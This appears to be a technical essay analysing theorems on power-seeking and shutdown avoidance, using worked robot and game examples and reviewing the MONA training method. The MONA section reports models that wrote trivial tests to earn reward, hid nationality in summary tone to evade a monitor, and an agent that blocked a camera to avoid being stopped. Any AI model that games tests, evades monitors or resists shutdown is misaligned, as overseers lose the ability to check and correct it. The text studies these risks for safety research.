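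This result comes from how the rule maps inputs to choices, not from there being two fruits and one ghost. Suppose we reverse the rule so that 1 leads to a fruit and the other five numbers lead to the ghost. The rule is then retargetable from the fruits to the ghost, and most inputs lead to death, although the environment is unchanged. A larger set of outcomes has an advantage when the input is a list of values for the outcomes and the choice follows those values. For other kinds of input, the advantage depends on how someone has set up the rule.

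The stubborn rule always chooses the ghost. It favours $A$ on every input, however the input is reshuffled, so it is not retargetable from $A$ to $B$. It corresponds to the heuristic "always step left". The opposite heuristic, "always step right", satisfies the conditions trivially, as the random chooser does.

For rules whose choices do not depend on the input, the test therefore shows only which option the rule favours, which anyone applying the test must already know. The theorem is informative when we know how a procedure responds to its input but there are too many possible inputs to check individually.

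### Rules that depend only on expected utility

Turner and Tadepalli's Theorem A.13 covers procedures whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the available options, so the conditions don't have to be checked separately for each one. These procedures include Boltzmann-style noisy choosers, satisficers, and the robot that always chooses the second-best outcome.

Each option in this theorem is an outcome lottery, a list of the probabilities that it leads to each outcome. An option with a known ending puts all its probability on that ending. The targeting parameter is a utility function $u$, which assigns each outcome a value, and a lottery's expected utility is the probability-weighted average of these values. Let $C$ be the set of all available lotteries, with subsets $A$ and $B$, and let $p(X\mid u)$ be the probability that the agent selects a lottery from $X$. For the agents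 in this class, this probability depends only on the expected utilities of the lotteries in $X$ and in $C$.

The theorem also requires $B$ to contain $n$ copies of $A$, meaning that there are $n$ reshufflings of the outcomes, each of which turns $A$ into a subset of $B$ and leaves the other copies unchanged. Doing any reshuffling twice must restore the original arrangement, as with a swap, and each must leave $C$ as a whole unchanged. Under these conditions, every orbit of utility functions has at least $n$ members that favour $B$ for each one that favours $A$.

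The proof relies on the fact that a lottery's expected utility stays the same if we relabel its outcomes and the utility function in the same way. An agent that responds only to expected utilities must then choose the relabelled lottery with the same probability as it chose the original, so long as the set of available lotteries has not changed. If $B_i$ is the copy of $A$ that $\phi_i$ produces, then $p(B_i\mid\phi_i\cdot u) = p(A\mid u)$, and likewise $p(A\mid\phi_i\cdot u) = p(B_i\mid u)$.

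Suppose the agent favours $A$ under $u$. Since $B_i$ is part of $B$, the agent cannot be more likely to choose from $B_i$ than from $B$. These facts give a chain of inequalities:

$$p(A\mid\phi_i\cdot u) = p(B_i\mid u) \le p(B\mid u) < p(A\mid u) = p(B_i\mid\phi_i\cdot u) \le p(B\mid\phi_i\cdot u).$$

The agent favours $B$ under the reshuffled utility function, so the reshuffling has reversed its choice. Every reshuffled function is admissible because Θ contains all utility functions.

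The reshuffled utility functions are also distinct. Applying $\phi_i$ gives the copy $B_i$ the high probability that $A$ had before. The other copies keep their old probabilities, none of which was higher than that of $B$. Under $\phi_i\cdot u$, the agent is therefore more likely to choose from $B_i$ than from any other copy. For any given utility function, at most one copy can be more likely than all the others, so each $\phi_i$ produces a different utility function. All three conditions of Definition 3.5 hold, so Theorem 3.6 applies.

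For procedures in this class, each copy of $A$ has the same probability as $A$ itself when averaged over an orbit. If the $n$ copies in $B$ do not overlap, the agent's average probability of choosing from $B$ is therefore at least $n$ times that of choosing from $A$. The player who presses "down" 59 per cent of the time is outside the class because the extra weight on "down" depends on which button it is, not on its reward.

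### Why the option set must stay the same

The requirement that $C$ stay unchanged is easy to miss because it holds automatically when every option leads to a different known outcome. For example, swapping stopping and sorting in {stopping, sorting, sweeping} gives the same set.

Suppose instead that the warehouse robot can stop, sort, or toss a coin to choose between sorting and sweeping. It cannot choose sweeping directly. Stopping, sorting and sweeping have utilities of 10, 6 and 0 in some order, and the robot chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

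| Stopped | Sorting | Sweeping | Coin toss | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0 | 3 | Stop |
| 10 | 0 | 6 | 3 | Stop |
| 6 | 10 | 0 | 5 | Sort |
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 8 | Sort |
| 6 | 0 | 10 | 5 | Stop |
| 0 | 6 | 10 | 8 | Coin toss |

Swapping the two outcomes turns the option "stop" into the option "sort", so {sort} contains a copy of {stop}, and the robot is perfectly optimal. But sorting does not beat stopping for most goals, because stopping is best for three goals and sorting for only two.

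In the last two rows, stopping is worth 6 before the swap and beats the coin toss, which is worth 5. After the swap, sorting is worth 6, but the coin toss is worth 8, so the coin toss now beats sorting. The coin toss has a chance of leading to sorting and none of leading to stopping, so it gains whenever sorting does. Relabelling the outcomes would turn the coin toss into one between stopping and sweeping, which is not among the robot's options. Turner and colleagues' long-run theorem from 2021 excludes such cases by requiring that the two sets share no states with competing options.

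Theorem A.13 requires much less of the agent than the 2021 results did, but it still requires an exact symmetry in the environment. Irregular randomness, such as a Pac-Man ghost that moves at random, can therefore make this theorem inapplicable, as it did the earlier ones.

Theorem 3.6 has no such requirement, since its conditions concern only how the choice responds to the input, and it does not assume a finite environment. To use it without the symmetry, however, one must show directly that the procedure meets the three conditions. Turner and Tadepalli wrote that they did not yet see how to apply the theorem to partially observable environments with infinitely many states.

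## Which non-optimal decision rules meet the condition and which do not

A decision rule can meet Theorem A.13's requirement that it depend only on expected utilities and still choose badly. In Proposition A.11, Turner and Tadepalli list seven rules that produce the tendency towards the larger option set, five of which do not describe an optimal agent.

The warehouse robot is enough to compare them. Stopping, sorting and sweeping are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The rules treat sorting and sweeping differently only because of their utilities, so the probability that the robot keeps running depends only on what stopping is worth. Stopping is worth 10 in two of the six reshufflings, 5 in two and 0 in two.

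### Seven rules on the same utilities

An optimal robot brings about the outcome worth 10. The two optimal rules differ only when outcomes tie. If stopping and sorting are both worth 10, one rule marks both stopping and running as optimal, while the other picks at random among the best outcomes and so stops half the time.

An anti-optimal robot brings about the outcome worth 0. Minimising a utility function is the same as maximising its negative, as Turner and Tadepalli point out, so the counting argument for optimal agents carries over. This robot is a useful extreme case because it finds the worst outcome as reliably as the optimal robot finds the best.

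Under the Boltzmann rule at a temperature of 1, outcomes with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 have weights of about 22,026, 148 and 1. The robot therefore chooses the outcome worth 10 about 99.3 per cent of the time.

A best-of-$k$ robot draws $k$ options at random, with repeats allowed, and takes the best of them. This is roughly how a planner behaves if it thinks of a few plans and carries out the most promising one. With $k = 2$ there are nine equally likely draws. The best outcome drawn is worth 10 in five of them, 5 in three, and 0 in one.

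A satisficing robot with a threshold of 3 picks at random between the outcomes worth 10 and 5. If the threshold were 11, no outcome would qualify, and Turner and Tadepalli's definition would give every outcome a probability of 0.

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizing in 2016 as a safer alternative to maximising. A quantilizing agent ranks its options by expected utility and draws at random from the top fraction $q$ of a base distribution over them. Proposition A.11 covers the case where the base distribution is uniform. With $q = 1/2$, the outcome worth 10 takes up one third of the base probability and the outcome worth 5 fills the remaining sixth of the top half, so the robot picks them with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. At $q = 1$ it chooses uniformly at random, and at $q = 1/3$ or below it is optimal.

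The table gives the probability that the robot keeps running, and the utility it obtains on average.

| Rule | Stopping worth 10 | Stopping worth 5 | Stopping worth 0 | Average | Utility obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.667 | 10 |
| Boltzmann, T = 1 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 9.97 |
| Quantilizing, q = 1/2 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 1 | 0.667 | 8.33 |
| Satisficing, threshold 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.667 | 7.5 |
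| Best of two | 0.444 | 0.667 | 0.889 | 0.667 | 7.22 |
| Random | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 5 |
| Anti-optimal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.667 | 0 |

The probabilities above for the optimal, anti-optimal, Boltzmann and satisficing rules agree with those Turner and Tadepalli tabulate for the same utilities at the Pac-Man fork. The other rows and the averages follow from the definitions.

According to the table's caption, two-thirds of the reshufflings strictly favour the larger set under all four rules, but this is true of only three. Under satisficing, the paper's own figures show two reshufflings that favour the larger set and four ties. The proposition still holds, because ties do not count against it and no goal makes this robot more likely to stop than to run. But "most goals favour running" is false of the satisficer in the everyday sense, since it is as likely to stop as to run for four of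 its six goals.

For six of the seven rules, the proposition also covers utility functions drawn at random from a distribution, and the orbit then consists of permuted versions of that distribution. For quantilizing, the seventh rule, Turner and Tadepalli prove the result only for single utility functions and conjecture that it extends to distributions.

### Why the average is always two-thirds

Every row of the table has the same average. The reason is a short calculation. Let $p_{10}$, $p_5$ and $p_0$ be the probabilities that a rule picks the outcome worth 10, 5 and 0. These three numbers are the same in all six reshufflings, because the rule responds only to the values. Stopping has each value in two reshufflings, so the average probability of stopping is

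$$\frac{2p_{10} + 2p_5 + 2p_0}{6} = \frac{p_{10}+p_5+p_0}{3} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

The calculation holds for any $p_{10}$, $p_5$ and $p_0$ that add up to 1, so it works for any rule that depends on utilities alone and always picks exactly one outcome. If the robot can choose among $N$ outcomes and $m$ of them keep it running, the average probability of running is $m/N$.

The last column shows that the utility obtained ranges from 10 down to 0, yet the probability of running, averaged over goals, is the same for every robot. The result holds even for poor optimisers because it depends on the size of the option set, not on the agent's skill. Skill affects which goals lead to stopping. The optimal robot stops when stopping is the best outcome, the anti-optimal robot stops when it is the worst, and the random robot is equally likely to stop whatever its goal.

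Real agents' mistakes are not a reason to dismiss the theorem, since noise of this kind changes nothing on average. But the theorem also gives no reason to expect a more competent agent to avoid shutdown more often than a less competent one with the same options. A less competent agent can even favour running under more goals. The Boltzmann robot favours running in four of the six reshufflings at a temperature of 1, but in all six above a temperature of about 10.4. Its choices are then so noisy that even when stopping is worth 10, the other two outcomes together are more likely.

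The model assumes some skill, because the robots can reliably bring about every outcome on their list of options. They are imperfect only in how they choose among those outcomes. If a robot had to pick the right one of two moves ten times in a row to avoid stopping, and moved at random, it would keep running about once in 1,024 attempts. It would keep running two-thirds of the time only if it could reliably reach each outcome and chose among them at random.

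### A prior in favour of stopping

The seven rules treat two outcomes with the same utility in the same way. Many policies do not. A policy's prior is the set of probabilities it gives to its options before the goal has any influence, and a programmer's defaults or earlier training (as in a pretrained language model) can make it very lopsided. Write $\rho_i$ for the prior probability of outcome $i$. A simple rule that combines the prior with a goal is

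$$p_i = \frac{\rho_i\, e^{u_i/T}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j \rho_j\, e^{u_j/T}.$$

With a uniform prior, this is the Boltzmann rule. As $T$ approaches 0, the rule becomes optimal if every outcome has nonzero prior probability. As $T$ grows, the goal has less influence and the policy approaches its prior, which is a heuristic policy.

The formula is also what a common form of reward training aims at. Suppose training rewards a policy for utility but penalises it for moving away from its prior, so that the score is

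$$\sum_i p_i u_i - T \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{\rho_i}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and $T$ now sets the strength of the penalty. Substituting the formula for $p_i$ above, which we call $p^*$, shows that the score of any policy $p$ equals $T \ln Z$ minus $T$ times the divergence of $p$ from $p^*$. This divergence is never negative and is 0 only when $p = p^*$, so $p^*$ has the highest score. Actual training only approximates this maximum.

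Now give the warehouse robot a prior of 0.98 on stopping and 0.01 on each of sorting and sweeping. This example does not come from Turner and Tadepalli, and its figures are a direct calculation from the formula. Take the case where stopping is worth 0 and the temperature is 2. The three weights are

- stopping: $0.98 \times e^{0} = 0.98$
- the outcome worth 10: $0.01 \times e^{5} \approx 1.484$
- the outcome worth 5: $0.01 \times e^{2.5} \approx 0.122$

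The two running outcomes have a combined weight of 1.606 out of 2.586, so the robot keeps running with probability 0.62. At a temperature of 4, the weights are 0.98, 0.122 and 0.035, and the probability of running falls to 0.14. The remaining cases work the same way.

| Temperature | Stopping worth 10 | Stopping worth 5 | Stopping worth 0 | Reshufflings that favour running | Average | Utility obtained |
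|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.602 | 0.996 | 4 of 6 | 0.533 | 9.31 |
| 2 | 0.0009 | 0.111 | 0.621 | 2 of 6 | 0.244 | 7.17 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.037 | 0.138 | 0 of 6 | 0.060 | 5.45 |

At a temperature of 1, the robot favours running for as many goals as the optimal robot does, though its average probability of running is about 53 per cent, compared with two-thirds for the optimal robot. At 2 it favours stopping for most goals, and at 4 for all six. The environment and the goals are the same throughout.

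Logarithms show what decides the matter. For sorting against stopping,

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{sort}}}{p_{\text{stop}}} = \ln\frac{\rho_{\text{sort}}}{\rho_{\text{stop}}} + \frac{u_{\text{sort}} - u_{\text{stop}}}{T}.$$

The prior term is $\ln(1/98)$, or about −4.6, so sorting needs a utility lead of about $4.6\,T$ to be as likely as stopping. At a temperature of 1, a lead of 5 is just enough. At a temperature of 2, the required lead is about 9.2, so only a lead of 10 is enough. At a temperature of 4, it is more than 18, which is larger than the lead under any goal in this orbit. When both running outcomes are counted, running is more likely than stopping under four reshufflings, a majority, at temperatures below about 1.09. This falls to two reshufflings between about 1.09 and 2.23, and to none above that.

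Sorting and stopping have the same average utility over the six reshufflings, so the last term of the equation averages to zero at every temperature. The average log odds between them therefore equal the prior log odds. With a uniform prior, running wins most of the time because it has two outcomes, each with even odds against stopping on average. With a prior of 98 to 1, a second running outcome makes very little difference.

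Like the player with extra weight on "down", this rule lies outside Theorem A.13, because the prior stays with stopping when we swap the utilities. If we swap the utilities of stopping and sorting at a temperature of 2, turning (5, 10, 0) into (10, 5, 0), the robot becomes even more likely to stop.

Even at a temperature of 1, the robot meets the condition only because its utilities are far apart. The theorem's conclusion has to hold in every orbit, including the one that contains the reshufflings of 1, 0.5 and 0. For those goals, a temperature of 1 has the same effect as a temperature of 10 would have for 10, 5 and 0, and none of them favours running. Utilities can be scaled down in this way for any temperature above 0, so the claim about most goals is false for this robot over all utility functions. It can be true only of a restricted set of goals whose utilities differ by enough to overcome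 the prior, a restriction the plain Boltzmann rule doesn't need.

A prior can also push the robot towards running. With a prior of 0.01 on stopping and 0.495 on each of the other two outcomes, the robot favours running in all six reshufflings at a temperature of 2. But it would keep running 99 per cent of the time even with no goal, because of the prior and not the number of running outcomes. Someone who tested the robot on many goals might mistake its behaviour for strong confirmation of the theorem.

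Quantilizing raises the same issue, because the method is meant to keep the agent close to a base distribution. According to the formula in Turner and Tadepalli's appendix, no option's probability can exceed its base probability divided by $q$. If the base distribution puts 0.98 on stopping and $q$ is one half, the robot runs with a probability of at most $0.02/0.5$, or 4 per cent, whatever its goal. For the robot to choose as an optimal one does, $q$ would have to be about 0.01. Proposition A.11 assumes a uniform base, which removes the feature that is supposed to make quantilizers safer. This assumption is convenient for the proof, but a designer who trusted a uniform distribution over outcomes would have little reason to quantilize.

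Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that their quantilizing result extends to any base distribution in which every option in the larger set is at least as likely as every option in the smaller one. This would cover base distributions that are neutral or favour running, but not those that favour stopping, which someone worried about an agent avoiding shutdown would choose.

### What options are worth to an agent that uses them badly

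These agents may tend to end up in the larger set of outcomes, but whether that amounts to seeking power depends on whose abilities the measure of power assumes. Turner and Tadepalli count a trained policy as power-seeking when its actions lead to states with high average optimal value, even if the agent itself could not achieve that value.

The warehouse robot shows the gap. If the six reshufflings are equally likely goals and only long-run reward counts, a stopped robot gets 10, 5 or 0, an average of 5. A robot that has ruled out stopping can still choose between sorting and sweeping, which are worth 10 and 5, 10 and 0, or 5 and 0. An optimal robot then gets 10, 10 or 5, an average of 8.33, so running has more POWER than being stopped. An anti-optimal robot in the same position gets 5, 0 or 0, an average of 1.67. It keeps running in four of the six reshufflings, even though on average it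 would achieve more for its goals if someone switched it off.

Appendix C of the 2021 paper gives the exact form of the version of POWER that follows the agent's own policies. Turner and colleagues describe the agent with a function, pol, that takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns a policy, informally the best policy the agent knows about. The new measure is

$$\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}_D(s,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}\left[\lim_{\gamma^*\to\gamma}(1-\gamma^*)\,V^{\text{pol}(R,\gamma)}_R(s',\gamma^*)\right].$$

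The average is over reward functions $R$ drawn from $D$, the action that the policy takes in $s$, and the next state $s'$. Like the original definition, it counts reward only from $s'$ onward, which leaves out the reward of the present state. $V^{\text{pol}(R,\gamma)}_R$ is the value of the policy that pol returns. If pol always returns an optimal policy, the two measures are the same.

Under the same assumptions, the "Utility obtained" columns in the two tables above give this measure for the robot's starting position. Being stopped has a value of 5 for every robot. For an optimal robot, having all three options open is therefore worth 5 more than being stopped. For a random robot it is worth the same as being stopped, and for an anti-optimal robot it is worth 5 less. For the robot with a prior of 0.98 on stopping, it is worth 4.31 more at a temperature of 1 but only 0.45 more at a temperature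 of 4. A robot with a strong enough prior on stopping is unlikely to use its options and, by this measure, loses little when they are removed.

In an appendix to his dissertation, Turner shows that ordinary POWER can still rank actions correctly for an agent that is close enough to optimal. He calls a policy ε-optimal if, from every state, its discount-weighted average reward per step is at most ε below the best possible. If an agent has such a policy for every reward function, its own POWER in any state is at most ε below the ordinary value. So if one action leads to more ordinary POWER than another by a margin greater than ε, it also leads to more POWER for that agent.

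The two-room example from the 2021 paper shows how demanding this is. The rooms' ordinary POWER differs by only 1/12, but the learner that never finds the right room's two rare actions falls 1/4 short of optimal there on average, so the guarantee does not apply. At the other extreme, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, even the worst policy is ε-optimal with ε = 1. Turner remarks that ε may have to be extremely small and that these results do not seem very interesting in practice. That seems right, since an agent must be nearly optimal for every goal in every state to qualify.

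Turner and colleagues draw a different lesson from the rooms, which is that a limited agent can gain power in two ways. It can move to a state where its present abilities count for more, which for the learner means the left room, or it can improve its policy, for instance by learning more about the environment. Their formal measure captures each of these separately but not the trade-off between them. For any given pol, the policies it returns are fixed rules that do not improve along the way, so the measure for the right room leaves out the two rare actions that the agent might find with a longer search. An agent that expected to learn could have good reason to go right, even though the measure for its present abilities is lower there.

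## Short-sighted agents and the difference between choosing actions and choosing outcomes

The seven rules in Proposition A.11 differ in how well they choose, but each one evaluates options by the outcomes they lead to, however distant. An agent can also choose perfectly but consider only its next state. The futures beyond that state then don't affect its choice, however many there are.

Turner and colleagues make this point about agents with γ = 0. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. At a fork with one next state on each side, the agent goes to the state with the higher reward, so left and right are equally likely to be optimal, even if left is a dead end and right leads to a thousand different endings.

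Proposition 6.9, the result about keeping options open, is still true here because the definition of "most" allows an exact tie. The part that rules out a tie when one side has extra options applies only to discount rates strictly between 0 and 1.

The even split depends on the next states having different rewards. Turner and colleagues define the optimal policies at γ = 0 as the ones that remain optimal as γ shrinks towards 0, which matters when the next rewards are equal. Suppose the corridor on the left and the junction on the right of the repaired Pac-Man fork are both worth 0, and only the three endings have rewards. At any γ above 0, the agent compares the endings, so it goes right for two-thirds of goals, as a patient agent would. An agent that ignored everything after the next state would be indifferent.

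### How the tendency fades with distance

Between the two extremes, the strength of the tendency depends on how patient the agent is and how far away the extra options are. The following calculation uses the same kind of random goals as Turner's papers but does not come from them.

An agent can stop, which gives it a reward of $a$ at every step from then on. Or it can continue through $L$ ordinary states, one per step, with rewards $x_1, \dots, x_L$, and then settle for good in the best of $m$ lasting options, whose reward is $b$. The rewards of all these states are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Counting from the first step after the choice, stopping earns $a/(1-\gamma)$ and continuing earns

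$$x_1 + \gamma x_2 + \dots + \gamma^{L-1}x_L + \frac{\gamma^L b}{1-\gamma}.$$

Multiplying both totals by $1-\gamma$ doesn't change which is larger. Stopping then scores $a$, and continuing scores

$$W = (1-\gamma)\left(x_1 + \gamma x_2 + \dots + \gamma^{L-1}x_L\right) + \gamma^L b.$$

The weights on the ordinary states add up to $1-\gamma^L$ and the weight on $b$ is $\gamma^L$, so $W$ is a weighted average of rewards and lies between 0 and 1. Since $a$ is uniform on that range and independent of $W$, the chance that $a$ falls below any particular value of $W$ is that value itself. The probability that continuing is optimal is therefore the average of $W$. Ordinary states average 1/2, and the best of $m$ uniform draws averages $m/(m+1)$, which gives

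$$P(\text{continue}) = \frac12 + \gamma^L\left(\frac{m}{m+1} - \frac12\right).$$

The bracketed term is the advantage a fully patient agent gets from having $m$ endings on one side and one on the other. Patience and distance affect the probability only through $\gamma^L$, which shrinks that advantage. With $m = 2$ and $L = 1$, the formula gives $1/2 + \gamma/6$, as in the original Pac-Man fork. With four lasting options, the probabilities are as follows.

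| Discount rate γ | Options 1 step away | 10 steps away | 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.605 | 0.500 |
| 0.99 | 0.797 | 0.771 | 0.610 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

At γ = 0.9, the advantage halves with roughly every 6.6 extra steps. At 0.99 it takes about 69 steps to halve, and at 0.999 about 693. Whether an agent counts as short-sighted therefore depends on the length of a step as well as on γ. For example, 69 steps is a long stretch of a board game but only about a second of a video game in which the agent acts every frame.

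Adding options does little to make up for distance. At γ = 0.9 with the options ten steps away, going from four options to a thousand raises the probability of continuing from 0.605 to 0.674. The limit for any number of options is also 0.674 to three decimal places, because the best reward can't exceed 1 and counts for only 35 per cent of the total.

The formula also assumes that the ordinary states on the way to the options are as good, on average, as the state the agent would stop in. This favours continuing, because people often have to work for their options. If the states on the way are all worth 0, the probability becomes $\gamma^L m/(m+1)$. With four options and γ at 0.9, continuing is best for more than half of goals only if the options are at most four steps away. At ten steps, it is best for only about 28 per cent of goals.

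Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources when the discount rate is near 1. The formula shows why they need this condition. Gathering resources usually takes many steps and yields little reward along the way, so an agent with even a moderately short horizon has much less reason to begin.

When the lasting options are directly next to the fork, $L$ is 0 and continuing is best with probability $m/(m+1)$ at every discount rate, including 0. For example, an agent that can move straight to any of four running states or to a stopped state avoids stopping for four-fifths of goals without looking beyond its next state. Short-sightedness removes the effect of more distant options but not of the immediate ones, whose number can be quite arbitrary.

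### Five buttons, one of them safe

Turner and Tadepalli show how much this matters with a five-button example from Montezuma's Revenge. An agent that follows immediate reward presses something other than "down" in four-fifths of the reshufflings. They suppose that every action except "down" kills the player, so the player dies in those same four-fifths.

A far-sighted optimal agent in this position presses "down" for most reward functions, because staying alive leaves more outcomes within reach. The two results are compatible because we reshuffle the immediate rewards of the five actions in the first case and the rewards of the outcomes they lead to in the second. Turner and Tadepalli note that the optimal agent here is retargetable across the later consequences of its actions, but not across the immediate actions themselves. It could not be retargetable in both ways, because if reshuffling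 its goals could turn every "down" into another action, it would choose something other than "down" for most goals.

A third agent falls between the two. Suppose the rewards belong to states, the four fatal actions all lead to the same game-over state, and the agent has γ = 0. It then compares two next states, game over and the state "down" leads to, and survives for half of goals. If "down" leads on to four lasting options, the three agents survive for the following shares of goals.

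| What the rewards belong to | How far the agent looks | Share of goals for which it survives |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | One step | 1/5 |
| States | One step | 1/2 |
| States | The long run | 4/5 |

The environment is the same in every row. Calling the agent "retargetable" without specifying over what does not tell us whether it tends to live or die.

Turner and Tadepalli list retargetability over actions among the cases in which their results are less worrying, and add that it is also less useful in practice. It is less worrying because an agent that we can direct only by changing the appeal of its next action has no general tendency to survive. Whether it avoids shutdown depends on how many of its actions happen to lead to shutdown. Such an agent is less useful because it is hard to direct towards a task that takes many steps.

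How an off switch works therefore matters. Suppose an office assistant program will shut down at six o'clock unless it takes one particular action, such as cancelling the shutdown, and it has a hundred other actions available. If it chooses actions by their immediate appeal, it will be shut down for about 99 per cent of its possible goals. A far-sighted agent that could achieve more by running overnight would find the one action that keeps it on. If the program instead had to press a stop button to shut down, and that were one action in a hundred, the short-sighted version would keep running for 99 per cent of goals. It would look determined to survive even though it takes no account of survival.

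### Why a majority at each step is not enough

An agent that chooses each action by its appeal may not survive long, even where most actions are safe. Suppose that at every step one action in five is fatal and the agent picks at random. It has an 80 per cent chance of surviving one step, but it is more likely than not to be dead after four, and its chance of surviving 20 is $0.8^{20}$, or about 1.2 per cent.

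A short-sighted agent with definite preferences does no better on average. If each action in each new state has its own independent random reward, the fatal action has the highest reward in a fifth of states. Most goals therefore favour a safe action at any one state, but an agent that passes through 20 different states survives for only about 1.2 per cent of goals.

Turner and Tadepalli's random chooser picks an outcome at random and then acts to reach it. They compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random.

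In the 20-step example, choosing actions at random gives a very different chance of survival from choosing outcomes at random. Suppose every safe action leads to a new state, so that there are $4^{20}$, or about 1.1 trillion, ways to be alive at the end. Each living state along the way also has one fatal action, which adds about a third as many ways to die. An agent that picks one of all these endings at random survives with probability 3/4. If all the deaths count as one ending, its chance of dying is about one in a trillion. An agent that picks actions at random, also without regard to any goal, survives about once in 87 attempts.

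The option-counting argument therefore requires an agent that can steer towards outcomes. A tendency towards larger sets of outcomes appears when search, planning or learning connects the agent's current action to the outcome it eventually reaches.

### Greedy choices that look far ahead

The theorems about optimal agents can apply to an agent that doesn't plan while it acts. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value is greedy, but correct Q-values already include later rewards, so the theorems apply to it in full.

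Whether the agent is retargetable depends on whether its Q-values are recalculated when the goal changes. At the Pac-Man fork with γ at 0.5, where game over is worth 3, the cherry 10 and the apple 5, the Q-values are 3 for left and 5 for right. If we swap the rewards of game over and the cherry and recalculate, the Q-values become 10 for left and 2.5 for right, and the agent walks into the ghost. Recalculating therefore retargets the agent over outcomes. An agent that kept its old Q-values would still go right, because the new rewards would not affect its choice.

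We could also leave the rewards alone and reshuffle the Q-values among the actions. The agent would then be retargetable over actions, and it would usually die if only one of five buttons were safe. But most of the reshuffled tables would not correspond to any goal over states. If four buttons lead to the same game-over state, any reward function over states gives them the same Q-value, so none can produce a table with five different values. Reshuffling Q-values therefore models errors in the agent's values rather than the changes in goal that reshuffling rewards would model.

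For this kind of agent, the γ in the distance formula is the discount rate used to train its Q-values. If that rate was 0.9, the agent will continue towards four options ten steps away for about 60 per cent of goals.

Training meant to produce a short-sighted agent can instead produce one that gives up immediate reward for later reward. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gave an early demonstration. Its agent repeatedly chose between cooperating and defecting in a game against its own previous move. Defecting always earned half a point more immediately, but cooperating raised the next round's reward by a full point. The agent was trained with γ = 0, so it should have defected.

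A simple learning algorithm learned to defect. Adding an outer process that copied the more successful of several learners often led to cooperation, because learners that cooperated had better rounds. Ordinary Q-learning, without the outer process, cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three runs out of five. It usually repeated its previous move, so most of its experience of defecting came right after another defection, when rewards were low. These were tiny problems with few runs, so they provide little evidence of how often the effect occurs in large systems. They show that setting the discount rate to 0 in the training algorithm does not guarantee a myopic policy.

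### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Google DeepMind researchers later turned the difference between a greedy choice and a short-sighted one into a training method called *MONA*, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). It aims to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour its designers would not want. It targets hacks that take several steps, each useless without the others, because people may fail to recognise such a plan even while watching it.

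Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts an agent's action to maximise its immediate reward plus everything it earns afterwards:

$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right].$$

MONA replaces the sum with a judgement by an overseer, who may be a person or another model, so that the agent maximises

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$, the approval, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to take steps whose benefits come later, but only if the overseer expects those benefits.

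Farquhar and colleagues prove that under this objective an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards when it chooses an action, whereas an agent under ordinary training has an incentive to control all of them. The first agent still has an incentive to influence its present reward and approval, for example by making a bad action look good to the person who judges it. MONA therefore does not prevent hacks that take a single step.

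They tested the method in three settings and gave the ordinary and MONA agents the same rewards. In two of the settings, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, and each episode had two steps. In the first of these settings, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program that earned reward for passing them. Another model checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and programs that passed them without solving the problem. Under MONA, it earned less reward in training but did better on tests it had not written.

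In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application and then decided on it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the right answer always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their finances only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the form, the ordinary model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed.

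One run accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it, and the results were much the same. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. In this setting, then, the results probably came mostly from the short horizon and very little from the approval.

#### A camera that works as an off switch

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, comes closest to the shutdown problem. An agent on a small grid can push two boxes, and it earns 1 point for each box that goes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode as soon as it sees a box go in. The designers want the agent to deliver one box. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can deliver both, because the episode continues after the first delivery.

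Blocking the camera loses the agent points immediately and benefits it only several steps later, by keeping it running. This is a small example of an agent preventing its own shutdown to achieve its goal. The researchers calculated the approval from the long-run values of a policy that behaves as intended, and gave it to agents with different horizons. The agent that optimised a single step delivered one box and left the camera alone. Agents with longer horizons received the same approval but learned to block the camera, so the approval alone did not prevent the blocking.

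Farquhar and colleagues set the longer horizons with a cut-off, which counts rewards fully for a fixed number of steps and ignores later ones. They contrast this with a discount rate, under which later rewards count for less but never quite for nothing. In the stop-or-continue example, if the agent gives equal weight to the next $H$ steps and none to later ones, the factor $\gamma^L$ becomes $1 - L/H$, or 0 if $H$ is no greater than $L$. With four options ten steps away, continuing is optimal for exactly half of goals under a cut-off at 10 steps, and for 65 per cent under a cut-off at 20 steps. A cut-off can completely remove the influence of distant options, provided the designer knows how distant they are.

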